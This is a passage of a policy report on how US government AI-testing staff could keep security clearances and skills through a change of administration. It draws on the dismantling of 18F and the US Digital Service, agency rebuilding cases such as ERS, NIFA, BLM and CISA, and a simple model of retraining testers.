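
A lapsed clearance also does not count against the person who held it. Jones notes that the government treats a resignation or layoff as an administrative matter, whereas anyone whose clearance it denies or revokes must wait at least a year to reapply.

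### Keeping a clearance outside government

An official can avoid a break by moving to another job that needs a clearance. National laboratories have many such jobs, and so do research organizations like RAND, which runs a federally funded center for the Pentagon. AI companies with classified government contracts need cleared staff too.

The employee does not have to use classified information all the time. DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)* covers cleared employees who no longer need access but will probably need it again. The company removes the employee's access but keeps its link to their record, keeps them in continuous vetting, provides annual training and passes on any reports the government requires. It can do this for as long as it reasonably expects the employee to need access again, and it makes that judgment itself. A former tester could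 therefore spend most of a year on unclassified evaluations at a cleared company without starting the two-year clock.

The same rules let a company take on someone whose eligibility is still current, even if the person has no classified work to do yet. But the company cannot maintain a clearance purely as a favor, and it must end its link to the person's clearance record if it sees no realistic prospect of classified work for them.

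Most independent testing groups cannot sponsor people for security clearances. An organization needs its own clearance first, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires one. METR could probably qualify if an agency hired it for classified testing, but not just to help former officials. A tester at METR or a university might instead do some consulting for a cleared contractor, since contractors can sponsor consultants as well as employees.

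Testers who want to keep both their skills and their clearances have fewer places to work than those who want to keep only one. A national laboratory may keep a tester's clearance active but offer little contact with the newest commercial models, while METR may offer that contact but not keep the clearance active.

### Revoking critics' clearances

A president can also revoke clearances. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs. Krebs had led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until Trump fired him in November 2020, after he rejected claims that fraud had decided that year's election. The order also suspended clearances, pending a review, at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The company said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned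 a week after the order.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. The New York Times reported that one of them was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI. Nguyen was still serving, so staying quietly in a technical job did not fully protect officials from losing their clearances.

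Courts have traditionally left clearance decisions to the president. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess decisions about individuals. They have been more willing to intervene when the government punishes a whole group. In 2025 four federal trial judges struck down orders that penalized the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, in part by telling agencies to suspend the clearances of people at the firms. The judges found that the administration was retaliating against the firms for their clients and causes. The government appealed.

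In December 2025 another trial judge, Amir Ali, blocked the administration from revoking whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance without an individual review. The ruling left agencies free to revoke it through their normal process. It came about nine months after Trump ordered the revocation, a long time for someone whose job depends on a clearance.

None of these cases involved an AI tester who had criticized the administration's AI policy. But the SentinelOne order gives companies with classified contracts a reason not to hire outspoken former officials, since hiring one could put other employees' clearances at risk. A tester who wants to speak freely may be safer at an organization with no clearances to lose. A later president could quickly restore a revoked clearance, but could not easily restore contracts or jobs people lost in the meantime.

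### How much AI testing is classified

Much useful testing, including Scale AI's chemistry test and the center's work on Kimi K3, needs no clearance. Testers need classified information mainly to judge whether a model's abilities match a real adversary's plans or to test knowledge that is itself secret.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 made an important part of cyber testing classified. It gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. These officials also had to set the threshold for treating a model as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet it, after consulting CISA, the Pentagon and White House advisers on cybersecurity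 and science. NIST, the center's parent agency, was only one of the bodies the officials had to consult when designing the process (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

Companies can choose whether to take part. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that the government then has up to 30 days to review a participating company's model before its release, less time than some in the industry expected. Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the order in May and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

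Trump's AI cybersecurity order gave the NSA the authority to decide which models matter most for cybersecurity. Federal testing predates the order, since the center had already evaluated unreleased models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks those evaluations when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

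Publishing a detailed test of a model's hacking ability could show criminals what to try, so there is good reason to classify such tests. But classification makes the work harder to pass on. A tester who leaves the government cannot take classified methods to METR or discuss them with former colleagues there, and someone recruited from METR in 2029 could not read the old results until their clearance came through.

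The NSA has many cleared career staff, most of whom will probably still be there in 2029. If it keeps testing new models, a later president could inherit a working cyber team even if the center has lost its own. But the classified process covers only cyber abilities, so it would not preserve expertise in chemical and biological testing, where the center also needs classified information.

### Clearances compared with vacant posts

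Vacant posts would limit restoration more than clearances would. At early 2026 average processing times, a new Secret case opened on inauguration day in 2029 would finish in mid-April, and a Top Secret case in mid-June. Many new staff could start unclassified work much sooner. They could run the first competent evaluation while waiting for clearance, as long as one or two cleared colleagues could tell them which dangers to look for and take the results to officials.

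A shortage of testers can last much longer than five months. Even METR, with its much higher salaries, could not fill its posts. An agency also cannot sponsor a clearance for a job that does not exist, so every month a new administration spends finding money or writing job descriptions delays the clearance too. Since 2004, federal law has let major-party candidates request clearances for likely transition staff before an election. A campaign that thought about AI testing early could include a few technical people in its request, though this would not give them jobs at the center.

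Clearances could become the tighter limit for some of the work. A president who wanted to rely on the NSA's classified tests in the first week would need staff already cleared to read them. Nuclear testing requires staff approved by the Energy Department, and experts who are not US citizens cannot fill cleared posts. If a future administration also classified biological and chemical testing, new staff could do much less while they waited for clearance.

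An official who is about to leave should give more weight to staying in practice than to keeping a clearance. Someone who had spent the last four years testing models at METR could get a new clearance within months. A colleague who had kept a clearance at a contractor but stopped testing models could read classified reports sooner, but would have to catch up on current methods before testing new models.

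## What happened to 18F and the US Digital Service

In February 2025, while NIST's AI testers were waiting to hear whether they would lose their jobs, the administration began dismantling two other technical teams, the US Digital Service and 18F. Some staff resigned in protest, some waited until the administration dismissed them, and some stayed. These teams built websites and software for public services, and many more people can do that work than can test AI models, but their case is the closest recent parallel to the AI testers' situation.

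### Two teams with different jobs

Both teams began in 2014, soon after HealthCare.gov, the Obama administration's health insurance website, crashed at launch. The Digital Service was part of the White House and worked on other agencies' most urgent technical problems. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the Digital Service hired engineers, designers and product managers, mostly from the private sector, typically for two-year tours. It had more than 200 staff in April 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

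18F worked more like a consulting firm. It belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and was named after the agency's address at 1800 F Street. Other agencies asked and paid for its help. In *Hillary Hartley and David Eaves on 18F, Its Origin, Legacy, and Lesson* (Frazier, Hartley and colleagues, 2025), Hartley, a co-founder of 18F, says that paying gave those agencies "skin in the game". By February 2025, 18F was charging $250 an hour and had completed about 450 projects. All its employees were in the top two grades of the ordinary federal scale, some in permanent jobs and some on fixed terms.

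### January to March 2025

On his first day in office, Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led in practice. Its staff re-interviewed the Digital Service's employees, some of whom later wrote that interviewers had refused to identify themselves and asked about political loyalty. On 14 February, about a third of the team received dismissal emails from an anonymous DOGE account.

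On 25 February another 21 people resigned together. In a public letter, they said they would not lend their expertise "to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions" (Nextgov/FCW, *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE*, 2025). A White House spokesman replied that career staff who did not align with the president or DOGE were "neither advised nor welcomed" to take part.

The conflict at 18F began when Thomas Shedd, who had worked for Musk at Tesla for eight years, took over GSA's technology division in late January. 18F's staff objected to GSA's closure of an employee diversity group, to meetings with DOGE interviewers they could not identify, and to giving Shedd and DOGE high-level access to their systems. On 1 February Musk wrote that 18F was "deleted". At 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March, Shedd emailed the staff that GSA was eliminating their office as "non-critical", according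 to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. GSA put them on leave immediately, so they could not hand over their work.

The Digital Service was especially easy to take over because it was part of the White House, where a new president could change its purpose with a single order. The AI testing center's senior officials would run the same risk if they moved there.

### How many people were involved

The published counts for the Digital Service are roughly consistent. Fortune (2025) reports that about 65 people remained after the February dismissals and that about a third of them then quit, which matches the 21 resignations. Nextgov/FCW puts the dismissals at 30 to 50. That implies a staff of roughly 95 to 115 in early February, so Goldman's "a third" is also about right. The April 2024 figure of more than 200 included support staff. Others counted then had probably finished their tours or accepted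 the administration's offer to resign with pay through September.

The closure of 18F affected about 90 people according to Nextgov/FCW's sources, and about 85 according to a GSA employee cited in Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*. Five former employees later brought a legal appeal for themselves and about 80 others, which also makes about 85. GSA had moved another 16 people to different offices shortly before the closure. If the published counts exclude them, 18F had just over 100 staff in February.

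| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Digital Service staff dismissed in mid-February | 30 to 50 |
| Digital Service staff who resigned together | 21 |
| Digital Service staff still in DOGE after that | 44 |
| 18F staff moved elsewhere in GSA | 16 |
| 18F staff dismissed | 85 to 90 |

### The work they left unfinished

*Interrupted projects*, by former 18F staff, describes 11 of their unfinished projects. The best known is Direct File, which 18F helped build and which let people file federal taxes for free with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). About 300,000 people in 25 states used it in 2025, even though GSA dismissed the 18F staff supporting it in the middle of the tax season. The administration canceled Direct File that autumn as a policy decision, so keeping its engineers would not have saved it.

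Other projects show more clearly what the government lost by closing 18F. At the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, the team had spent three months interviewing people about the forms that drinks producers submit for approval. GSA closed 18F before the team could finish its recommendations, so the bureau had to abandon the project or pay a contractor to start the research again.

After 18F closed, the administration wanted to continue one of its projects. 18F had been helping the Council on Environmental Quality create a common data format for environmental reviews, so that agencies could more easily reuse each other's findings and approve projects faster. Trump also wanted faster permits, and the former staff say a new executive order cited their work. The council had to spend time bringing a new team up to speed, and its members had to drop other work. The former staff have an obvious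 interest in showing that closing 18F did harm, and they do not say how long the delay was. But their account suggests that a government with good documents and capable people can resume abandoned technical work, though with some delay.

18F was unusually well prepared for this. Hartley says every project started as a public code repository, and the team blogged about its methods and sometimes its failures. The AI testing center can publish much less of its work.

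### What resigning, waiting and staying achieved

The 21 people who resigned together got national press coverage, but there is no sign that they changed the administration's plans. Their resignations put little pressure on the administration because DOGE wanted them to go, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice would predict. A Digital Service employee told Goldman that a DOGE representative only encouraged staff to quit when they asked her about future recruiting. The 21 did avoid doing work they considered harmful, which may have mattered more to them than changing DOGE's plans.

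Most of 18F's staff waited for dismissal and so could challenge it. In May 2025 they appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints of unfair treatment. 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) argues that GSA retaliated against them for their supposed politics, their support for diversity programs and their objections to the handling of sensitive data. The only reason GSA gave was that it had abolished their positions, but the former staff say it was advertising some very similar jobs within about 30 days. Trump had also dismissed the board's chair (ClickOnDetroit, 2025). The appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to the former staff's one-year update (18F, 2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. Waiting gave them a legal claim and a public record of their objections, much as Matthew Yglesias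 had advised, but it did not keep the team together. Even if they win, most of them will have been in other jobs for a long time.

Those who stayed at the Digital Service could do little to continue its old work. One employee told Goldman he was finishing a project alone because DOGE had dismissed everyone else on his team, and he planned to resign when it was done. Amy Gleason, a former senior adviser at the Digital Service, became DOGE's acting administrator, but DOGE kept cutting. According to the introduction to Vinton's *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, the Musk-era version of the Digital Service formally ended on 4 July 2026 without a final report. The 16 people who moved to other GSA offices may have done the most to keep 18F's experience in government, though only as individuals. There is little public information on what they did next.

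By March 2026 many former 18F staff were working for state and local governments, nonprofits, startups and companies that build public technology. Alumni have stayed in touch through groups such as We the Builders, a nonprofit whose founding partners include a former Digital Service engineer. In January 2026 We the Builders, the Alliance of Civic Technologists and Technologists for the Public Good published *One year in*, which advises people taking federal technology jobs to "document everything", partly because the records would help with rebuilding. The Shorenstein Center's *The Story of the United States Digital Service* describes an oral history that two founding members have compiled. However, no alumni group appears to have kept one of the old teams working together on government software.

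None of the three courses preserved a working team. A later president could rehire many of these people, who still have the skills, but would have to form new teams. AI testers who leave government have one advantage over them, because METR and Britain's AI Security Institute already have teams that do similar work.

### The Biden administration's AI recruits

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a government-wide hiring drive, the National AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported at least 172 hires by the end of March 2024, with at least 72 more planned by the end of August. Some of these people built AI systems, while others wrote policy or managed programs. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter for the drive, says she helped hire about 250 people in less than a year, which is close to the task force's total of 244 reported and planned hires.

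In April 2025 Quirarte estimated that about 10 percent of her recruits, or roughly 25 people, still worked for the government. This was one person's estimate, made after she had resigned 23 days into the Trump administration. But *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett 2025) reports that several other former officials said most of the recruits had gone. Quirarte had worked for different administrations in California and had planned to stay, but she left because the atmosphere of fear made good work impossible.

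The recruits' terms of employment made them easy to remove. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) explains that many were still on probation when the mass dismissals began. Others had temporary appointments. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation too, but NIST dismissed such people much more sparingly. A president who rebuilds the testing center in 2029 could reduce this risk by hiring permanent staff early, so that they finish probation well before the next change of administration.

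The government soon wanted such people again. In early April 2025, before Bennett's article appeared, the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems.

### Tech Force and the other replacements

The administration's main replacement is Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. It initially aimed to recruit 1,000 people. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that only 10 had started work by May 2026, about 60 by June, and about 500 by mid-November. Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), said the program was "going really well".

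Tech Force has more than twice as many people as 18F and the Digital Service together had in early February 2025, which is evidence against a former 18F employee's prediction that the government would never attract such talent again. But the old teams mostly hired experienced people, and 18F's staff worked together in one office, whereas Tech Force spreads its recruits among agencies. Comparing headcounts therefore overstates how much the administration has replaced.

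The program also ran into old hiring obstacles. The Energy Department's chief information officer said it took a long time to onboard people even after Tech Force had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs a GSA program that checks the security of cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and then spent time on administrative leave because of it. A testing center that tried to hire quickly in 2029 could face both slow onboarding and difficulties with the veterans' preference.

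The Pentagon has its own branch of Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). A House bill would give Tech Force recruits a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The White House also set up a National Design Studio to improve government websites, but the size of its staff does not appear to be public.

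One Biden-era program, the US Digital Corps, survived. It gives early-career technologists two-year fellowships in agencies, followed by permanent federal jobs. It was in the same GSA division as 18F in 2024, but it graduated its largest class so far in July 2026, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026). Its fellows may have been less conspicuous because they were junior and worked in many agencies. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) found that OPM had meanwhile returned to several of the Biden administration's recruiting methods.

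### Complaints about cost and politics

The administration called 18F non-essential consulting, which it was cutting across the government. Federal News Network describes earlier problems that gave critics a stronger case. Inspector general audits in 18F's first years found that it broke federal and GSA rules and cost more than it earned in fees. In 2023 the inspector general also found that 18F had misled agencies about Login.gov, a service for signing in to government websites, which did not meet a federal standard for checking identity.

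GSA tried to fix the problems after each audit, and Federal News Network says 18F had regained some of its customers' trust. The former staff say that by 2025 agencies wanted more help than 18F could provide, and that their work "mostly paid for itself", which implies it still needed some subsidy. But customers paid $250 an hour for the staff's time, so dismissing them would save much less than their salaries suggest. Mikey Dickerson, the Digital Service's first head, warned of a similar false economy there, because agencies without their own experts would rely more on contractors and be less able to judge the contractors' work.

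Critics of 18F objected to its politics. A post that Musk shared called it a "far left government computer office", and the conservative Daily Wire had published an article about the unit's internal culture, with the names and pictures of many of its LGBTQ+ staff. 18F's staff openly defended its diversity programs, and GSA had paid for half the working time of the people who led the diversity group. The staff replied that they were nonpartisan civil servants, many of whom had served under presidents of both parties.

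Their support for diversity programs is not evidence that they slanted their technical work. The administration also had narrower remedies and used them, closing the diversity group in January and canceling Direct File in the autumn. It could have done both without dismissing the engineers working on weather forecasts or permits.

### Plans for a successor

Some supporters of the old teams don't want to restore them as they were. In *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*, Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann (2026) drew on the Federation of American Scientists' conversations with government digital teams. They concluded that the field had no shared strategy and could not grow under existing hiring rules. They also thought it had come to treat building a team as an achievement in itself. In their view, good teams had produced good services but had seldom changed how the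 rest of an agency worked.

The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* proposes a strong central digital department, modeled partly on Britain's and Germany's, to set standards and build systems that every agency can use. Congress would have to make technologists as easy to hire as lawyers, so that teams no longer depended on temporary exceptions. *Sacred Cows*, also from the Federation, raises the question of why agencies should keep relying on outside rescue teams instead of building the skills themselves.

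The federation also wants agencies to organize permanent teams around services the public needs, such as passport renewal. It expects a new administration to be less likely to disband such a team because the service would have to continue. This is plausible for passports, but the federation's best example is Direct File, which the administration canceled. People still had to file taxes, but the government did not have to offer Direct File as a way to do it.

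AI testing has the same weakness, because companies can release models whether or not the government tests them. If a law required the center to test every important new model, an administration could not quietly drop the work, though a hostile one could still satisfy the law with superficial tests.

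## How fast governments have rebuilt technical staff after deep cuts

An agency that has lost many of its specialists can fill the empty posts before it regains the lost experience, because enough of the new people must first become able to work unsupervised and teach others. Tech Force, for instance, has quickly hired hundreds of technologists, but few of them have been in government for long. In the best documented American case, two agencies regained their headcount in less than three years but probably needed about five to regain their experience.

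### Two research agencies move to Kansas City

In August 2018 the Agriculture Department announced that it would move two research agencies out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study farming, food and rural life. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year for agricultural research and education. In June 2019 the department chose Kansas City and gave the affected staff until the end of September to move or leave.

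Over half of the staff at the Economic Research Service (ERS) and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) left when the agencies were moved out of Washington. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) reports that each agency had about 150 permanent full-time staff in July 2020, down from 273 at ERS and 288 at NIFA in September 2018. The Department of Agriculture had predicted in its own briefing papers that 65 to 75 percent of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved, but it assumed that nobody would when it estimated the savings.

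The agencies then hired quickly. By June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent staff and NIFA had 323, more than before the move. They did not regain their experience nearly as fast:

| Permanent full-time staff in September | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS, all staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| ERS, more than two years' service | 229 | 177 | 88 | 83 |
| NIFA, all staff | 288 | 197 | 183 | 246 |
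| NIFA, more than two years' service | 236 | 165 | 56 | 51 |

In the year to September 2021, ERS and NIFA each grew by more than 50 people, while their number of experienced staff kept falling. Everyone on staff that month who stayed would have had at least two years' service by September 2023, but ERS was losing about 17 people a year and NIFA about 24. At those rates, ERS would have had roughly 210 experienced people in September 2023 and NIFA about 200, still fewer than in 2018. Unless many former employees came back, the agencies probably did not regain their 2018 levels of experienced staff until 2024.

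Their output recovered sooner. ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, but it published about its usual number of research reports in 2021, when two-thirds of its staff had been there for two years or less. NIFA's median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, then fell below its level in any of the previous five years. GAO's measures of output had largely returned to normal by September 2021, although in February of that year a former head of ERS had said that the agencies' ability to do their jobs "doesn't exist anymore", according to KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021).

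This is good evidence against assuming that a depleted agency will be useless for years. But GAO counted reports and measured processing times, and did not judge whether the newcomers' research was as good as their predecessors'. Poor work would also be harder to notice in AI testing than in economics.

### A budget office that lost seven of its eight staff

NIFA's budget office was much closer in size to an AI testing team. It lost seven of its eight people in fiscal year 2019. NIFA hired four replacements between September and December 2019 and three more by March 2020, while five people from another Agriculture Department agency helped occasionally.

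The office was late with NIFA's capacity grants, which support research and teaching at public universities. None of the 2020 grants had received a payment by the end of March, whereas at least a third had by then in each of the previous three years. Nearly all had received one by the end of May, and payments were on time again the next year. So a small office can recover within a year if it follows an established procedure and can borrow people who know it. AI testers have fewer such procedures and far fewer colleagues to borrow.

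Both agencies also lost managers, which slowed their recovery. ERS went from 32 managers and supervisors in September 2018 to 20 two years later, and NIFA went from 38 to 25. Officials told GAO that they had too few managers to help make hiring decisions. An AI testing center that lost its senior staff would have the same difficulty, and its remaining managers might mistake confidence for skill when hiring testers.

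Remote work helped NIFA rebuild its staff. It hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, and officials thought these posts attracted more candidates. The AI center could also offer remote posts for unclassified work, but staff who handle classified material would still have to work in a secure office.

### The Bureau of Land Management's headquarters

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages public land, mostly in the western states, moved most of its headquarters posts out of Washington at about the same time. It told 176 people to relocate, and 41 agreed. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* found that vacant headquarters posts rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020, then fell to 142 by May 2021.

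The recovery after 14 months was less complete than those figures suggest, because BLM had also transferred some headquarters posts to its state offices and eliminated others, which left fewer to fill. In January 2021 it still had 18 percent fewer permanent headquarters staff than when it announced the move. It had filled some headquarters posts by promoting people from the state offices, which could not always replace them because of hiring restrictions. It also relied more on temporary reassignments. Almost all of the 13 managers GAO interviewed said this had hurt their office's performance.

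The number of BLM headquarters staff with at least 25 years in the Interior Department, BLM's parent, fell by 34 percent between January 2016 and January 2021. The number in the state offices, which did not move, fell by 29 percent, so much of the headquarters loss was probably ordinary retirement. The managers still thought it mattered. One said that some people had left without writing down how to do their jobs, while another said their office had coped through good records, training and help from the state offices.

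The next administration also slowed the rebuilding. On 20 January 2021, the day Joe Biden took office, the Interior Department restricted senior hiring for 60 days while it reviewed its decisions. Some limits on headquarters hiring remained in May because officials did not want to fill posts until the new secretary decided where to locate them. In September the secretary announced that the headquarters would return to Washington. A president who wanted to restore AI testing in 2029 could easily lose several months in the same way, by redesigning the center before letting it hire.

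In November 2021 GAO recommended that BLM write a long-term plan for its workforce. BLM had one by January 2025, the month Trump returned to office. GAO reports that by May 2026 BLM had paused the plan.

### CISA tries to hire again

ERS, NIFA and BLM kept most of their posts and the money to fill them. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lost staff because the administration wanted it to be smaller. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. As of June 2026, according to MeriTalk, its latest published figure was 2,389, a drop of 28 percent. More people left in 2026 during a long shutdown of its parent department, Homeland Security, and most reports now say CISA has lost about a third of its staff.

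Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reports that about 774 of them took a buyout. Cybersecurity Dive found that those who left by June 2025 included many senior and mid-level career officials. An agency that offers buyouts widely has little control over whom it loses, and the people with the best job offers elsewhere have the most reason to take a buyout.

CISA's leaders changed course within a year. In November 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, wrote to staff that about 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant and that CISA had to hire "by the end of fiscal year 2026". Cybersecurity Dive obtained the memo. Filling the posts was much slower:

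- On 23 March 2026 Gottumukkala's successor, Nick Andersen, told staff that the department had approved 329 "mission critical" hires, according to Doubleday, in *CISA eyes plan for more than 300 new hires*.
- In June Andersen expected to have made 180 tentative job offers by the end of the month, MeriTalk reports.
- On 25 June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that CISA would hire about 600 people after the Senate confirmed a new director, and that this would take roughly 12 months or longer. The administration's own budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts.
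- On 9 September about 250 recruits were still waiting for their security clearances, as Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reports.

CISA was also short of staff to process new hires. Andersen's hiring priorities included the overworked support offices that handle tasks such as clearances, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CISA had gone almost two years without a confirmed director when the Senate held a hearing on Michael LoSapio's nomination to lead it on 19 November. LoSapio promised to report to senators on the gaps left by the cuts (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). But a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to delay his confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Mullin's 12 months had therefore not begun.

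Mullin's target is reasonable if CISA gets the money and leadership. Axios reports that the agency added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, or about 630 a year. Some of them probably replaced people who had left.

Nobody has published a count of the experience CISA lost. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked GAO in August to assess which capabilities had gone. Some of the damage is already known. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* found that CISA never replaced its chief AI officer and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos, though other agencies did. Companies also found it harder to know whom at CISA to tell about threats.

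The Internal Revenue Service had even more trouble filling posts. It expected to hire about 2,200 people to help with the 2026 tax season but had hired only 50 by the end of 2025, according to its inspector general, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### An office that never reopened

In 1995, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised lawmakers on science and technology since the 1970s. The law that created OTA is still in force, but Congress has never paid to reopen the office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gradually took on similar work and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, more than 20 years after OTA closed.

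The other cases are a favorable sample because someone decided to rebuild those agencies, whereas Congress never restored OTA's funding. A statute would not protect the AI center if Congress withheld its money, just as OTA's did not. The Environmental Protection Agency shrank during Trump's first term and grew under Biden, but it lost a much smaller share of its staff, so it is weak evidence of how an agency recovers from losing half or more.

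| Case | Cause | Staff lost | Headcount regained | Experience regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS and NIFA | Relocation | Over half | In under three years | Probably in about five years |
| BLM headquarters | Relocation | 135 of the 176 told to move | Still 18 percent down after 18 months | Unknown |
| CISA | Cuts, buyouts and a shutdown | About a third | Not by November 2026 | Unknown |
| OTA | Congress ended its funding | All | Never | Never |

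If AI testers resign from posts that Congress still funds, their center will be in roughly the same position as ERS and NIFA. If the administration also abolishes the posts, a later government will have to find money and create jobs before it can hire anyone.

### A simple model of rebuilding

To see how much each remaining tester matters, suppose the center needs 30 experienced testers, and each one can train two newcomers a year while still running tests. The number of experienced testers then triples every year, so a center that starts with *E* of them has *E* × 3ᵗ after *t* years, until it reaches 30.

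If the center tripled its staff each year, it would grow from ten people to 30 in one year. Starting with three, it would have 9 after one year and 27 after two, and would pass 30 only in the third year. Losing seven of the ten would therefore delay the center by two years.

A fourth stayer would save a year compared with three, because four people become 12 and then 36. Part of that saving comes from counting in whole years, since the center with three stayers is only three people short after two years. The more reliable result is that cutting the starting team to a third of its size adds about a year. A center with no stayers cannot start training until experienced people arrive from outside.

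The model assumes that a year is long enough to train a tester, that nobody leaves, that good recruits and money are always available, and that newcomers can start at once. The last assumption is clearly wrong. Suppose instead that the first newcomers take six months to hire and clear, and that the center recruits later groups in advance so that they cause no further delay. Suppose also that former testers come back from outside government, still in practice and able to train others immediately:

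| Stayers | Returning testers | When they return | 30 experienced testers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – | Month 18 |
| 3 | 7 | By month 6 | Month 18 |
| 3 | 7 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| 3 | 4 | By month 6 | Month 30 |
| 3 | 0 | – | Month 42 |
| 0 | 10 | By month 6 | Month 18 |

Seven returning testers can fully make up for the seven who left if they return by month 6, when the first newcomers arrive. They lose no training time before then, because the six-month hiring delay leaves the testers who stayed with no one to train either. Testers who return after month 6 cannot finish training anyone by month 18, so the center would need 21 of them to meet that date. Testers who spent their time away writing policy papers might need three months to catch up, so they would have to return by month 3.

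Staff who stayed could run a competent evaluation in the new president's first weeks, an advantage the table leaves out. A center where nobody stayed would have to wait until somebody came back.

### How many would return, and how many would stay

If only three or four of seven former testers were willing to return, the center would reach full strength about a year later than if all had stayed. Their return depends on pay, family, politics and whether their new employers can spare them, and nobody has good figures on how many AI testers would come back.

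People outside government can train others too. If each person trained two others a year, the model's rate, one person who left in January 2027 would have become a group of nine by January 2029, and seven would have become 63. The center would then need only one in nine of them to join. Testers who stayed at a center with a flat budget could train few newcomers over the same two years, because the center could not afford to hire them. This is the model's most favorable case for leaving. It requires that outside groups find suitable recruits, which METR was struggling to do in 2026, and that some of those recruits accept government pay.

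Some people who plan to stay will leave anyway. ERS lost 34 people, about 11 percent of its staff, in fiscal year 2018, mostly before anyone there knew of the move. If the center had ten testers in December 2026 and lost them at that rate, about eight would remain in January 2029. Those eight could bring the center to 24 testers in one round of training, so two returning testers would be enough to close the gap. Losses could easily be higher at a center whose staff cannot publish their main results and can earn far more elsewhere. At 25 percent a year, five or six of the ten would remain.

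### How well the cases fit the model

The Kansas City agencies' experience somewhat supports the assumption that one experienced person can train two newcomers. In September 2021 ERS had almost exactly two newer employees for each one with more than two years' service, and NIFA had nearly four. Both agencies were productive again by then. So two newcomers per trainer may even be a cautious estimate, at least for economists and grant managers, who have partly learned the work before they arrive.

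Training testers may take more than one year, though. If it took two years, ten stayers would reach 30 in month 30 instead of month 18, and three stayers would need six and a half years. AI agents might shorten the training somewhat.

The model also depends on trainers having time to train. An experienced NIFA employee told KCUR that she had gone from running two or three programs to as many as seven, and was two years behind. Three testers who had to evaluate every important new AI model would be similarly overloaded. If they were too busy to train anyone in their first year, the center would reach 30 experienced testers in month 54 instead of month 42.

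Six months is also an optimistic hiring delay. NIFA's budget office took about that long, but CISA was slower. About 250 of its recruits had yet to start almost six months after the department approved its list of hires and ten months after the memo calling for them. BLM's new leaders kept some posts empty while they decided what they wanted. With a 12-month delay, a team with ten testers who stayed would reach 30 experienced testers in month 24, but former testers would have until month 12 to return.

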